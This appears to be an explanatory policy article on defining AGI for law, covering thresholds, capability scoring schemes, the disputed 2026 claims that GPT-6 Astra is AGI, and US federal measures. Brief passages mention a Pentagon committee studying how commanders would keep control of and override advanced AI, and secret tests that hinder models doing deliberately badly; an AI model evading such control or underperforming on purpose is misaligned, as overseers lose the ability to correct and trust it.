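# Defining AGI for Policy: Thresholds, Capability Indicators and Measures of Impact

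## What the terms mean and what a legal definition has to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. People disagree about how wide the range must be, how well the system must perform, and which humans it must match. For years researchers could leave these questions unsettled because little depended on the answers. But governments and companies now write AGI and related ideas into laws, safety policies and contracts, where the wording determines who has a duty and when it begins.

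METR's *AGI*, a primer from a research group that tests AI models, traces one early definition to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud used the term for machines that could stand in for human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". The best-known definition today comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

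Nearly every word of that definition is open to argument. "Most" might mean 51% or 95%, and it could refer to jobs, hours or wages. It is also unclear whether physical work counts. METR, for its own purposes, excludes it and requires expert-level performance on the vast majority of non-physical work, including months-long projects. Weitzel, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 article in the *Wayne Law Review*, objects that on OpenAI's wording AGI arrived in the Victorian era, since by 1901 machines had taken over most of the work that was economically valuable in 1700. The objection is not fatal, because a plough is hardly autonomous, but it shows that the charter doesn't specify which year's work counts. People move to new tasks as machines take over old ones, so a system that could do most of the paid work of 2018 might manage much less than half of the paid work of 2035. The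 principles OpenAI published in 2026 also put less weight on AGI than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds humans across most or all cognitive domains. METR defines it, in short, as a system more capable than 100% of skilled humans at intellectual tasks. Some legal texts use the word in other senses.

Transformative AI is defined by its effect on society rather than by the machine's abilities. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines it as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". A machine could cause such a transition without thinking like a person, and so could a collection of narrower machines.

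By the end of the decade, people were calling AI "transformative" in everything from consultancy reports to White House statements. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) tried to make the term more precise by defining three levels. All three require "practically irreversible" change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and a broad rise in productivity would be one sign of it. Radically transformative AI also shifts the basic measures of human progress and well-being, and only this level matches the agricultural and industrial revolutions. A system can therefore be "transformative" under this scheme and still fall well short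 of what Karnofsky meant by the term, which is also what most people now mean by it.

### Four things a definition can measure

The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates three stages that people tend to conflate when arguing about AGI. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Later, people build it into widely used products and workflows. Later still, it begins to affect productivity, employment, national security or relations between states. A footnote adds a fourth approach, based on inputs such as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the system. Definitions of advanced AI can therefore be based on inputs, capability, deployment or effect on society.

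The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap reflects an expectation that employers will be slow to adopt what already works. Some of it is probably due to phrasing, since answers in the same survey shift by ten to fifteen years when the question changes but the definition stays the same. History gives some support to the first explanation, as American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors. But ChatGPT, which didn't require buildings to be rewired, reached 100 million users within two months.

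The four kinds of test can give very different results for the same system, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a mid-sized company builds a model called Wren. Training it takes little computing power because Wren learns mostly from the outputs of larger models. It does as well as a typical professional in most office occupations, but it can't keep track of any project that lasts more than a week. Only the company's own staff use it in the first year, but by the third year it has 60 million users.

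| What the test measures | Invented test | Wren in year one | Wren in year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More than 10²⁵ operations of training compute | Fails | Fails |
| Capability | Matches a typical professional in most office occupations | Passes | Passes |
| Deployment | More than 45 million users a month | Fails | Passes |
| Effect on society | Output per hour worked grows twice as fast as in the previous decade | Fails | Fails |

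A legislator can choose the row that fits the concern without settling whether Wren "is AGI", a question with no single answer here. If the concern is that someone could steal a copy of Wren and use it to attack a power grid, only the capability test gives any warning, because the danger exists while the model is still on the company's servers. A labour ministry can wait for the last two rows. Sarma and colleagues likewise argue that capability should inform safety and security measures, while policy on jobs and education can follow economic change, which leaves more time to watch and adjust. In a series of wargames in 2024, their colleagues at RAND found that the policies players recommended varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

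The first row is the weakest of the four as a description of AGI. Sarma and colleagues call input measures crude because the same amount of compute can yield very different abilities, and a developer can stop just short of the threshold. They also see the appeal of these measures. Officials can observe an input more easily than an ability, and a developer usually knows before training begins how much compute it will use, which is why Europe and California both use compute in their laws.

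The capability row is also difficult to apply because AI systems tend to have uneven capability, far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. Weitzel's example is GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, it outscored most people who sit the American bar exam, though the size of its lead is disputed. It also miscounted the Rs in "strawberry" as two, and judged by such mistakes it would have ranked below a schoolchild. The word "general" does not specify how much one failure counts against many successes, so any test that scores AI against people has to settle this.

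### What the law needs from a definition

People define AI for at least three reasons, according to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review by the Institute for Law and AI that collects 101 definitions of 69 terms. Engineers want a goal to build towards, social scientists and officials want to study how the technology affects the world, and regulators want to identify the systems, and the people behind them, to which a rule applies. A definition that serves one of these purposes well can be useless for another. For example, transformative AI is defined by an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The concept is useful to a historian or an economist, but it cannot determine which developers need a licence in advance, because the impact has not happened yet.

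The first requirement of a legal definition, which a scientific one need not meet, is that the people it might cover can work out in advance whether it applies to them, ideally before they release a model or even start to train it. LawAI notes that with definitions based on social impact, it may only be possible to tell in retrospect. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone avoid this problem by defining their levels by the *potential* for change, but this turns the definition into a forecast, on which honest forecasters can disagree.

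A regulator must also be able to prove that a system meets the definition. A court has to rule on that question and cannot leave it open for years, as scientists can. The company often holds the evidence. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek put the training cost of its V3 model at about $5.5 million, some observers suspected it of understating the figure, but outsiders had no simple way to check. Capability is no easier to prove, since a laboratory test can establish a narrow skill but may be weak evidence of the broad, real-world abilities that worry governments most.

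A legal definition can also be gamed by someone who follows its wording but defeats its purpose. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s was meant to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, and its drafters worded this as a ban on placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union developed a system that could carry nuclear warheads through space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit.

Finally, the definition has to stay valid as the technology changes. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and initially set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so fast that officials had to raise it six times within a decade. LawAI reports that the controls still became less effective at keeping computing power from American adversaries and may have harmed national security by holding back the domestic industry.

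Both rules relied on a *proxy*, something easy to measure that stands in for what the rule is about. Orbit stood in for weapons in space, and processor speed for military usefulness. When a proxy stops matching the rule's purpose, or never quite matched it, the law still applies according to the proxy. LawAI calls this "governance misspecification."

A *threshold* is a stated line whose crossing triggers a duty, a review or a prohibition. The deployment test in the table uses an existing threshold, the 45 million monthly users at which the European Union's Digital Services Act treats an online service as "very large". An *indicator* is a quantity that officials track over time and that triggers nothing by itself. A minister may act on the unemployment rate, for example, but no company breaks the law when it rises. Much confusion in AI policy comes from using indicators as thresholds. A rough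 measure can be good enough to show a trend but too imprecise to justify a fine.

A definition is *over-inclusive* if it covers systems the rule was not meant for. Weitzel's example is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that convinced many users it understood them, even though its whole script fitted on a page and a half. A law aimed at "human-like" machines would cover it. A definition is *under-inclusive* if it misses systems the rule was meant for. If a legislature had banned abusive AI images in 2018 and defined AI by generative adversarial networks, the image-making technique then in common use, the ban would have missed most image generators by 2024, when developers had moved to a different method. Weitzel argues that "human-like" has both faults, because legislators want to regulate powerful machines, and a machine can be powerful in ways that no human is.

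### A hundred attempts to define AI

Weitzel gathered one hundred definitions of AI from the laws, strategies and international agreements of 62 countries and international bodies, and classified each element of their wording. Thirty-two of the hundred turned out not to define AI. A quarter of the jurisdictions use wording that, read literally, would cover a sundial or a basic calculator.

Australia's definition begins with "an engineered system", but people engineer almost everything they make on purpose, so that element alone would also cover a sundial. Forty-eight of the definitions describe AI as a "system", and no law or policy in the survey explains where a system ends. Weitzel imagines an app that hires outdoor workers and uses a weather app to work out how many it needs that day. European law would class the hiring app as high-risk. If the weather app is part of the same "system",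 the EU's AI Act may apply to its makers even if they don't know the hiring app exists.

Weitzel's numbers should be read with caution because he did not aim at a complete list and did the sorting himself. He also counts summit declarations alongside statutes, and leaving AI undefined matters little in a declaration that imposes no duties, though some binding laws leave it undefined too. A court is unlikely to fine a sundial maker, so the practical harm falls on developers of ordinary software, who cannot tell whether a definition covers them. Defining AGI is harder than what these drafters had to do, which was only to separate AI from other technology. A definition of AGI has to specify a degree of ability within AI, and nobody agrees on the scale.

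Weitzel doubts that a precise definition is possible and suggests that legislators choose whether they would rather cover too much or too little. For autonomous weapons he would cover too much, since the worst outcome is a developer designing a system to avoid the rule. For telemarketing he would cover too little and accept some unwanted calls. The alternative is to leave AI out of the statute and regulate the harm, or the company, directly. Aspen Digital, a policy programme that has published a handbook of legal AI definitions, makes a similar case for laws whose aims do not depend on whether a system counts as AI. Discrimination and unsafe products, for example, were problems long before machine learning.

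The handbook also draws attention to how much of the work in existing laws falls to the words around the definition, such as "developer", "deployer" or "consequential decision". The same description of a powerful model can be harmless in a reporting rule and ruinous in a ban. To judge a definition, then, one has to look at the whole arrangement it belongs to, and five questions bring out most of what matters:

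1. What does someone measure? It may be an input, a capability, the extent of use or an effect on society, and it may be a proxy for something else.
2. Where does the line fall? Some rules give a number, others a phrase that an expert or a judge has to interpret.
3. What does crossing it trigger? The consequence can be anything from a form to fill in to a criminal penalty, and a heavier one calls for a firmer line.
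4. Who decides that a system has crossed it? The developer, a regulator, an outside panel and a court have different information and different reasons to want a particular answer.
5. How can the line move? This matters more in the United States since 2024, when the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision weakened the power of federal agencies to interpret the terms that Congress writes. In the European Union, by contrast, the Commission can itself amend the criteria that pick out the most capable general-purpose models.

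## Scoring AI against human abilities, and the 2026 claims that AGI has arrived

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to define AGI, and it borrows from the tests that psychologists give to people. It describes AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has long criticised the AI industry's claims. The definition covers only cognitive ability, not automation or economic growth. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that profit is a poor guide to intelligence because a product with no intelligence, such as the iPhone, can earn billions.

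### Ten domains with ten points each

The tests come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed through factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has three layers: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests clinicians now use follow it to some degree. One standard version lists 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones and made ten domains for machines from the rest, so a robot's sense of touch does not count toward its score.

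| Domain (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film straight after watching it | 2 | 4 |
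| Long-term memory storage | Recall a short story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after someone has rotated it | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Pick the larger of two numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Some later work gives GPT-5 58%, an older figure that the current version of the paper has replaced.

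Within each domain, points go to narrower abilities, many of which have a suggested pass mark. A system earns both points for science if it would get the top grade in at least two of physics, chemistry and biology in the American Advanced Placement exams, which are university-level exams for school pupils. It earns four points for not making things up if, without searching the web, it invents answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Another four points depend on Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver works out the rule behind a grid of shapes. The puzzles come from two private sets, and the system takes them once in words and once in pictures. Each time, a result below the human median earns nothing, one between the 50th and 90th percentiles earns one point, and anything higher earns two.

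To test long-term memory, the tester tells the system a story or a phone number, gives it 48 hours' worth of other experience, and then asks for the information in a new session. The system is not allowed to use a search tool. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero.

The authors gave every domain the same weight because they did not know which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, scores on puzzles like Raven's predict scores on most other tests, which might justify giving reasoning more weight, but the authors doubt that the same correlation holds for AI. This is a problem for the whole method as well as for the weights. A short test can reveal a lot about a person because human abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who can prove theorems, for example, can almost certainly remember yesterday's conversation. An AI can have one of these abilities without the other, so passing one test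 is weaker evidence about everything else.

The "well-educated adult" is also a more demanding standard than the phrase suggests. Nine in ten people fall below the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices by definition, so most graduates would lose points there. The paper acknowledges that a score of 100% describes someone who has mastered everything on the list, which is different from having a degree.

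Anyone can grade a system under this scheme. It specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, because developers can train a model on a fixed set, and graders are expected to use the best tests available at the time. The scheme allows for the possibility that two graders may arrive at different totals, which is acceptable for an indicator but not for a threshold.

As of August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The models of 2026 are far more capable than either, but their scores on this scale are unknown.

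### A score of 90% with no memory

A system that gets full marks in nine domains and none in long-term memory storage scores 90%. It could pass a bar exam and compose a passable song, but it would retain nothing from one day to the next. As a social worker or project manager, it would be useless unless somebody kept notes for it. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example, call the condition a form of "amnesia", and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because a score of 90% for speed adds nine points to the total even if the system can't retain anything.

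One alternative is to require a pass in every domain. Suppose the pass mark is 80%, and a second system scores exactly 80% in everything. The forgetful system has the higher average, 90% to 80%, but only the second system passes in every domain. GPT-5 would pass in three domains out of ten.

There are also rules between these two. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a formula with an adjustable exponent, *p*:

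score = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten domain scores as percentages. When *p* is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more, and in the limit only the weakest domain counts. At *p* = 0 the result is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. On the older figures, GPT-5 scores 58% at *p* = 1, 50% at *p* = 0.5, 16% at *p* = 0 and 0% at *p* = −1. Fourati averages the results over *p* from −1 to 1, giving GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

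These lower numbers are less rigorous than they look. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so GPT-5 gets 16% only because Fourati replaces its memory score of zero with a tiny positive number. Replacing it with 1% would give about 39%. Fourati notes in support that 24% is close to GPT-5's score on a separate reasoning test, but the two scales are unrelated, so the match may well be a coincidence. The formula is more useful for showing where improvement would matter. Raising GPT-5's memory score from zero to 30% would add three points to its average but increase its geometric mean from 16% to about 55%.

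Hendrycks and colleagues count only a score of 100% as AGI, so a system must pass in every domain. If a legislator adopted that definition as written, a system that wrote software or planned military campaigns well could still miss the threshold by failing a test of rhythm. Lowering the threshold to 90% would admit a system that can't store new memories. A minimum score for each domain would avoid both results, although someone would have to justify ten separate pass marks. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that some of the most dangerous systems could arrive before AGI. They define "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI" separately, by what the systems could do to people, so a system could meet either definition without passing the rhythm test.

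### DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI*, an earlier scheme published in 2023 by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates systems separately on performance and generality instead of adding abilities together. "Emerging" systems are about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. "Competent" ones match at least the median skilled adult, "Expert" ones the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" ones the 99th, while "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. A chess engine is superhuman and narrow, while ChatGPT in 2023 was emerging and general.

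The two axes prevent a common confusion, because a spectacular result in one field raises a system's performance level without making the system more general. "Competent AGI" is the level that best matches what most people have meant by AGI. No public system had reached it, on the evidence from 2024 and 2025 that Aguilera Briones (2026) reviewed in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. But the scheme requires competence across a "wide range" of tasks without listing them. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, sees the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues as an attempt to fill that gap. By May 2026, DeepMind had also published its own taxonomy of ten cognitive domains, with a $200,000 competition to design tests for them, according to Agentic Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026).

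### "AGI has arrived"

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). In an interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived".

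Huang had an obvious interest in saying so. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and had another 400,000 on the way, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026). TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted that this was his second such announcement of the year. Brockman was vaguer about what he meant. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer affected the company's contract with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept, according to a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026).

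Neither man named a definition or a test. For *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, which runs an academic conference on the subject, collected tests that researchers had proposed since Turing's imitation game of 1950 and compared them with what was known about Astra. Astra had no results on many of them. Some require a robot, including the coffee test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine walks into an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee.

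The available results varied widely. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which tests research-level mathematics, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with the work of another. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Outside mathematicians had not yet examined the solution. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only put it into a form that a computer could check.

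Critics tended to apply the strictest possible rule. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at something trivial that an eight-year-old can do. He may well be right, but people also fail at trivial things, and a single failure rules out AGI only if AGI means passing every test. Marcus said that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objected in turn that Marcus, who had helped to write a definition of AGI, was now judging Astra by a different list of ten feats, several of which the consultancy considered closer to superintelligence. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed that list earlier and would accept eight successes as strong evidence of generality. A published score for Astra on the scale Marcus co-wrote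 would have been a better answer to both sides.

The announcements had no legal effect. On the day of the launch, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that American review of new models before release was voluntary and that Europe had no check before release.

### One model with scores of 62.7% and 99.9%

The strongest evidence for Brockman's view came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple computer games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. ARC Prize, which runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so it counts the actions a player uses as well as the games a player finishes. Before the launch, it tried the games on about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people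 who completed that level.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness called the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software around a model that controls, among other things, what it can remember between requests. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations. With it, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. It was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the best run compared with $26,000 with the standard harness.

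The harness affected Astra's score far more than the amount of reasoning did. Constantin (2026) noted in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that with reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. The most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol had run in the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still much higher than Sol's score.

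Constantin's headline overstates the case a little. Nothing in ARC Prize's account suggests that the adapter contains any knowledge of the games. It lets Astra keep its earlier thoughts, as a person playing the same game would. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, and Hendrycks and colleagues would probably agree. They call it a "capability contortion" when developers use a long record of the conversation to make up for missing memory, and argue that the method fails on work that lasts for weeks.

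The right score depends on the purpose. A scientist who wants to know what the model has learned may prefer the lower figure. A regulator worried about misuse should take the higher one, because customers, or anyone who stole the model, could use the same features. A rule that refers to a test score has to specify the harness, or the developer will choose it. The required success rate matters just as much. According to Huxiu, Astra could work alone for 12 hours on tasks where a 50% success rate was enough, but for only 70 minutes if the rate had to be 80%.

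ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI. It had said in advance that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which most real-life situations lack. Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme gives one point out of 100 to the ability closest to what ARC-AGI-3 tests. ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, and Astra nearly completed it in September. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the adapter. A law that used ARC-AGI-3 as its threshold would have needed a new one within six months.

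### Who decides what counts

In June 2026, three months before Astra, Aguilera Briones gave reasons to think that people debating whether AGI has arrived are not all arguing about the same thing. DeepMind's levels measure performance and breadth, Hendrycks and colleagues measure a profile of human abilities, and ARC Prize measures how efficiently a system learns. These are different quantities, so better evidence about the machine won't resolve the disagreement. Huxiu argues that the dispute is evidence against Brockman, because people would stop arguing if AGI had really arrived, but this assumes they all mean the same thing by AGI.

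To show this, Aguilera Briones took one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and judged it under five families of definition. The claim held only where task performance was the only criterion. It failed under DeepMind's levels, the human profile and the test of learning. It couldn't be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. A sixth position rejected the question. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and the evidence predates Astra. The verdict on learning is the most outdated, because it relied on a 2025 competition in which the best entry solved 24% of the puzzles. The general finding doesn't depend on any one of these results.

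If evidence can't settle the matter, it is important who chooses the definition. Companies and academics, many of them American, wrote the definitions in circulation. Most governments had no part in writing them, and Huxiu observes that Chinese developers, for all their progress, didn't either. Aguilera Briones calls countries in this position "definition-takers". They lack "definitional sovereignty", the institutional capacity to contest an imported threshold, certify whether a system meets it and revise it with public accountability. Aguilera Briones proposes asking who wrote a definition, what they stand to gain, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it and who may change the definition.

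A country can have this capacity while using someone else's definition of AGI, but it needs people who can run the tests and a legal right of access to the models. Most countries have neither. *A Definition of AGI* does better on these questions than a chief executive's post on social media, because its tests are mostly public and outsiders can repeat them. But nobody has the authority to certify a score, and it is unclear who could change a pass mark if a law depended on it.

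The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender would rather drop the term. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, they argue that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing phrase for a collection of different technologies, and that talk of machines with general intelligence draws attention away from what companies are automating now and whom it harms. They are also suspicious of the idea of general intelligence, which has a long association with eugenics and with attempts to rank races. This objection applies directly to any definition built on intelligence tests. They advise lawmakers to name the system, the task and the people affected.

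The reply is that a measurable version of AGI is useful even if the word is not. The table of ten scores showed in 2025 that GPT-5 had mastered school mathematics but could not remember a phone number for two days, which is useful to anyone deciding where to allow such a system to work. Hendrycks and colleagues add that without a concrete definition, the criteria for AGI keep shifting as machines improve. Hanna and Bender's objection is strongest against using "AGI" as a legal trigger, because who has a duty would then depend on one contested word. It has less force against tracking the ten scores as an indicator, which a ministry could do without adding them up or calling the total AGI.

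## AGI and "Super Intelligence" in United States federal documents

In December 2025 the United States Congress wrote "artificial general intelligence" into a statute without defining it. The omission has done little harm, because no company's duties depend on the term. President Donald Trump signed two executive orders on AI in 2026. The June order identifies models by their hacking ability and doesn't mention AGI. The September order uses "superintelligence" for all AI, however limited.

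### A Pentagon committee on AGI

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets American defence policy each year. Congress treats it as a must-pass bill, so members use it to carry AI provisions that might fail on their own. One such provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws, required the Secretary of Defense to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The Deputy Secretary of Defense chairs it jointly with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Most other members are the deputy heads of the military services, the under secretaries in charge of purchasing, research, intelligence and finance, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer.

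The committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, from AI agents to chips modelled on the brain. It has to study whether America's adversaries are pursuing AGI and how to defend against them, and work out how commanders would keep control of such systems and override them. The committee must meet at least every three months. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part will be public. The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027.

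Section 1535 defines "artificial intelligence", by reference to an older defence act, and "innovation ecosystem", but not AGI. An earlier bill with much of the same wording, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), defined AGI as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems built for specific tasks. Senator Mike Rounds introduced the bill in July 2025 to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" with nearly the same members and the same reporting date as in Section 1535.

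That definition would have settled very little. Like OpenAI's charter, it doesn't specify how much counts as "most", and the word "potential" makes it looser still, since someone could argue that a half-trained model has the potential to match a person. The final text avoids some of this difficulty. The committee Congress created studies advanced AI in general, with AGI as one case, whereas Rounds's committee would have studied AGI alone. Its members can therefore do much of their work even if they think AGI is a meaningless term.

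Readers of the statute have to find a definition elsewhere. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* explained the provision using IBM's description, in which AGI can match or exceed people "across any task". This is much stricter than "most cognitive tasks". A committee using IBM's version might conclude that AGI is a distant prospect, while one using Rounds's might conclude that it is almost here, and their recommendations would probably differ. RAND found the same sensitivity to definitions in its wargames.

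The committee can state which meaning it is using, and Congress can disagree. The committee's decisions don't require any developer to register a model or stop training one, and the worst likely result is a poor report. Leaving the term undefined may even help, because senior officers who have only a few meetings can prepare for several kinds of system instead of arguing about which ones qualify.

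Congress was more exact elsewhere in the same act, where a definition determined what the Pentagon had to do. Section 1533 requires the department to assess its "major" AI systems by January 2028, and a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. This threshold measures deployment, although part of the concern is capability. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, that it could miss some of the most powerful systems, which may have only a few users.

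Basumallik and colleagues found no public evidence, as of 30 June 2026, that the Pentagon had set up the committee on time or that the committee had met. The act does not require the department to announce either step, so both may have happened without public notice. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days. According to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026), he wanted the committee to identify the most influential people in Chinese AI and to examine what sabotage of frontier models might look like.

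A precise definition of AGI would not help with several of the committee's problems. The committee has no staff or budget of its own, and Basumallik and colleagues estimate that it may meet only three or four times before its report is due. They worry that its members will delegate the work to subordinates who can satisfy Congress's requirements but can't resolve the harder disagreements.

### Early access to models that are good at hacking

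Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has a more immediate purpose. Because a model that can find software flaws is useful to whoever has it first, Trump wanted the government and the operators of critical infrastructure to have time to repair their systems. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches.

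The order applies to "covered frontier models", but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order doesn't define them. Instead, the order gave several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold at which a model is covered. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the government's civilian cyber-defence agency.

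A developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help to choose those partners. That release may come well before the public one. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

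All of this is voluntary for developers. They needn't ask whether a model is covered, and because 30 days is a maximum, a company could offer a week and stay within the framework. The order also bars reading these provisions as authorising mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

For identifying dangerous models, this has advantages over a definition of AGI. It measures the ability that worries the government, whereas the 2023 order that Trump revoked used training compute to decide which models developers had to report. A model can qualify whatever its other weaknesses, as with Hendrycks and colleagues' "Cyberwarfare AI". The NSA can also move the threshold as models improve, without a new law from Congress. Because the tests are secret, developers will find it harder to train a model to do well, or deliberately badly, on them.

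Because of this secrecy, a developer can't work out for itself whether its model is covered, and outsiders can't check whether the threshold is sensible or why the NSA has moved it. This would be a serious defect in a law with penalties. It matters less here because a developer can ask whether its model is covered, and the order sets no penalty for not asking.

The order's coverage is a bigger problem. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The order is also restricted to cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. That scope is too narrow if the aim is to catch dangerous models in general, but not if the aim is only to protect computer networks.

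It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Seeing this gives other developers a strong reason to cooperate, so an NSA designation probably has more influence than the text of the order gives it.

### Renaming AI

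On 22 September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that American documents would call AI "super intelligence", as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order doesn't change the wording of statutes or of existing regulations and contracts, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) by the law firm Wiley.

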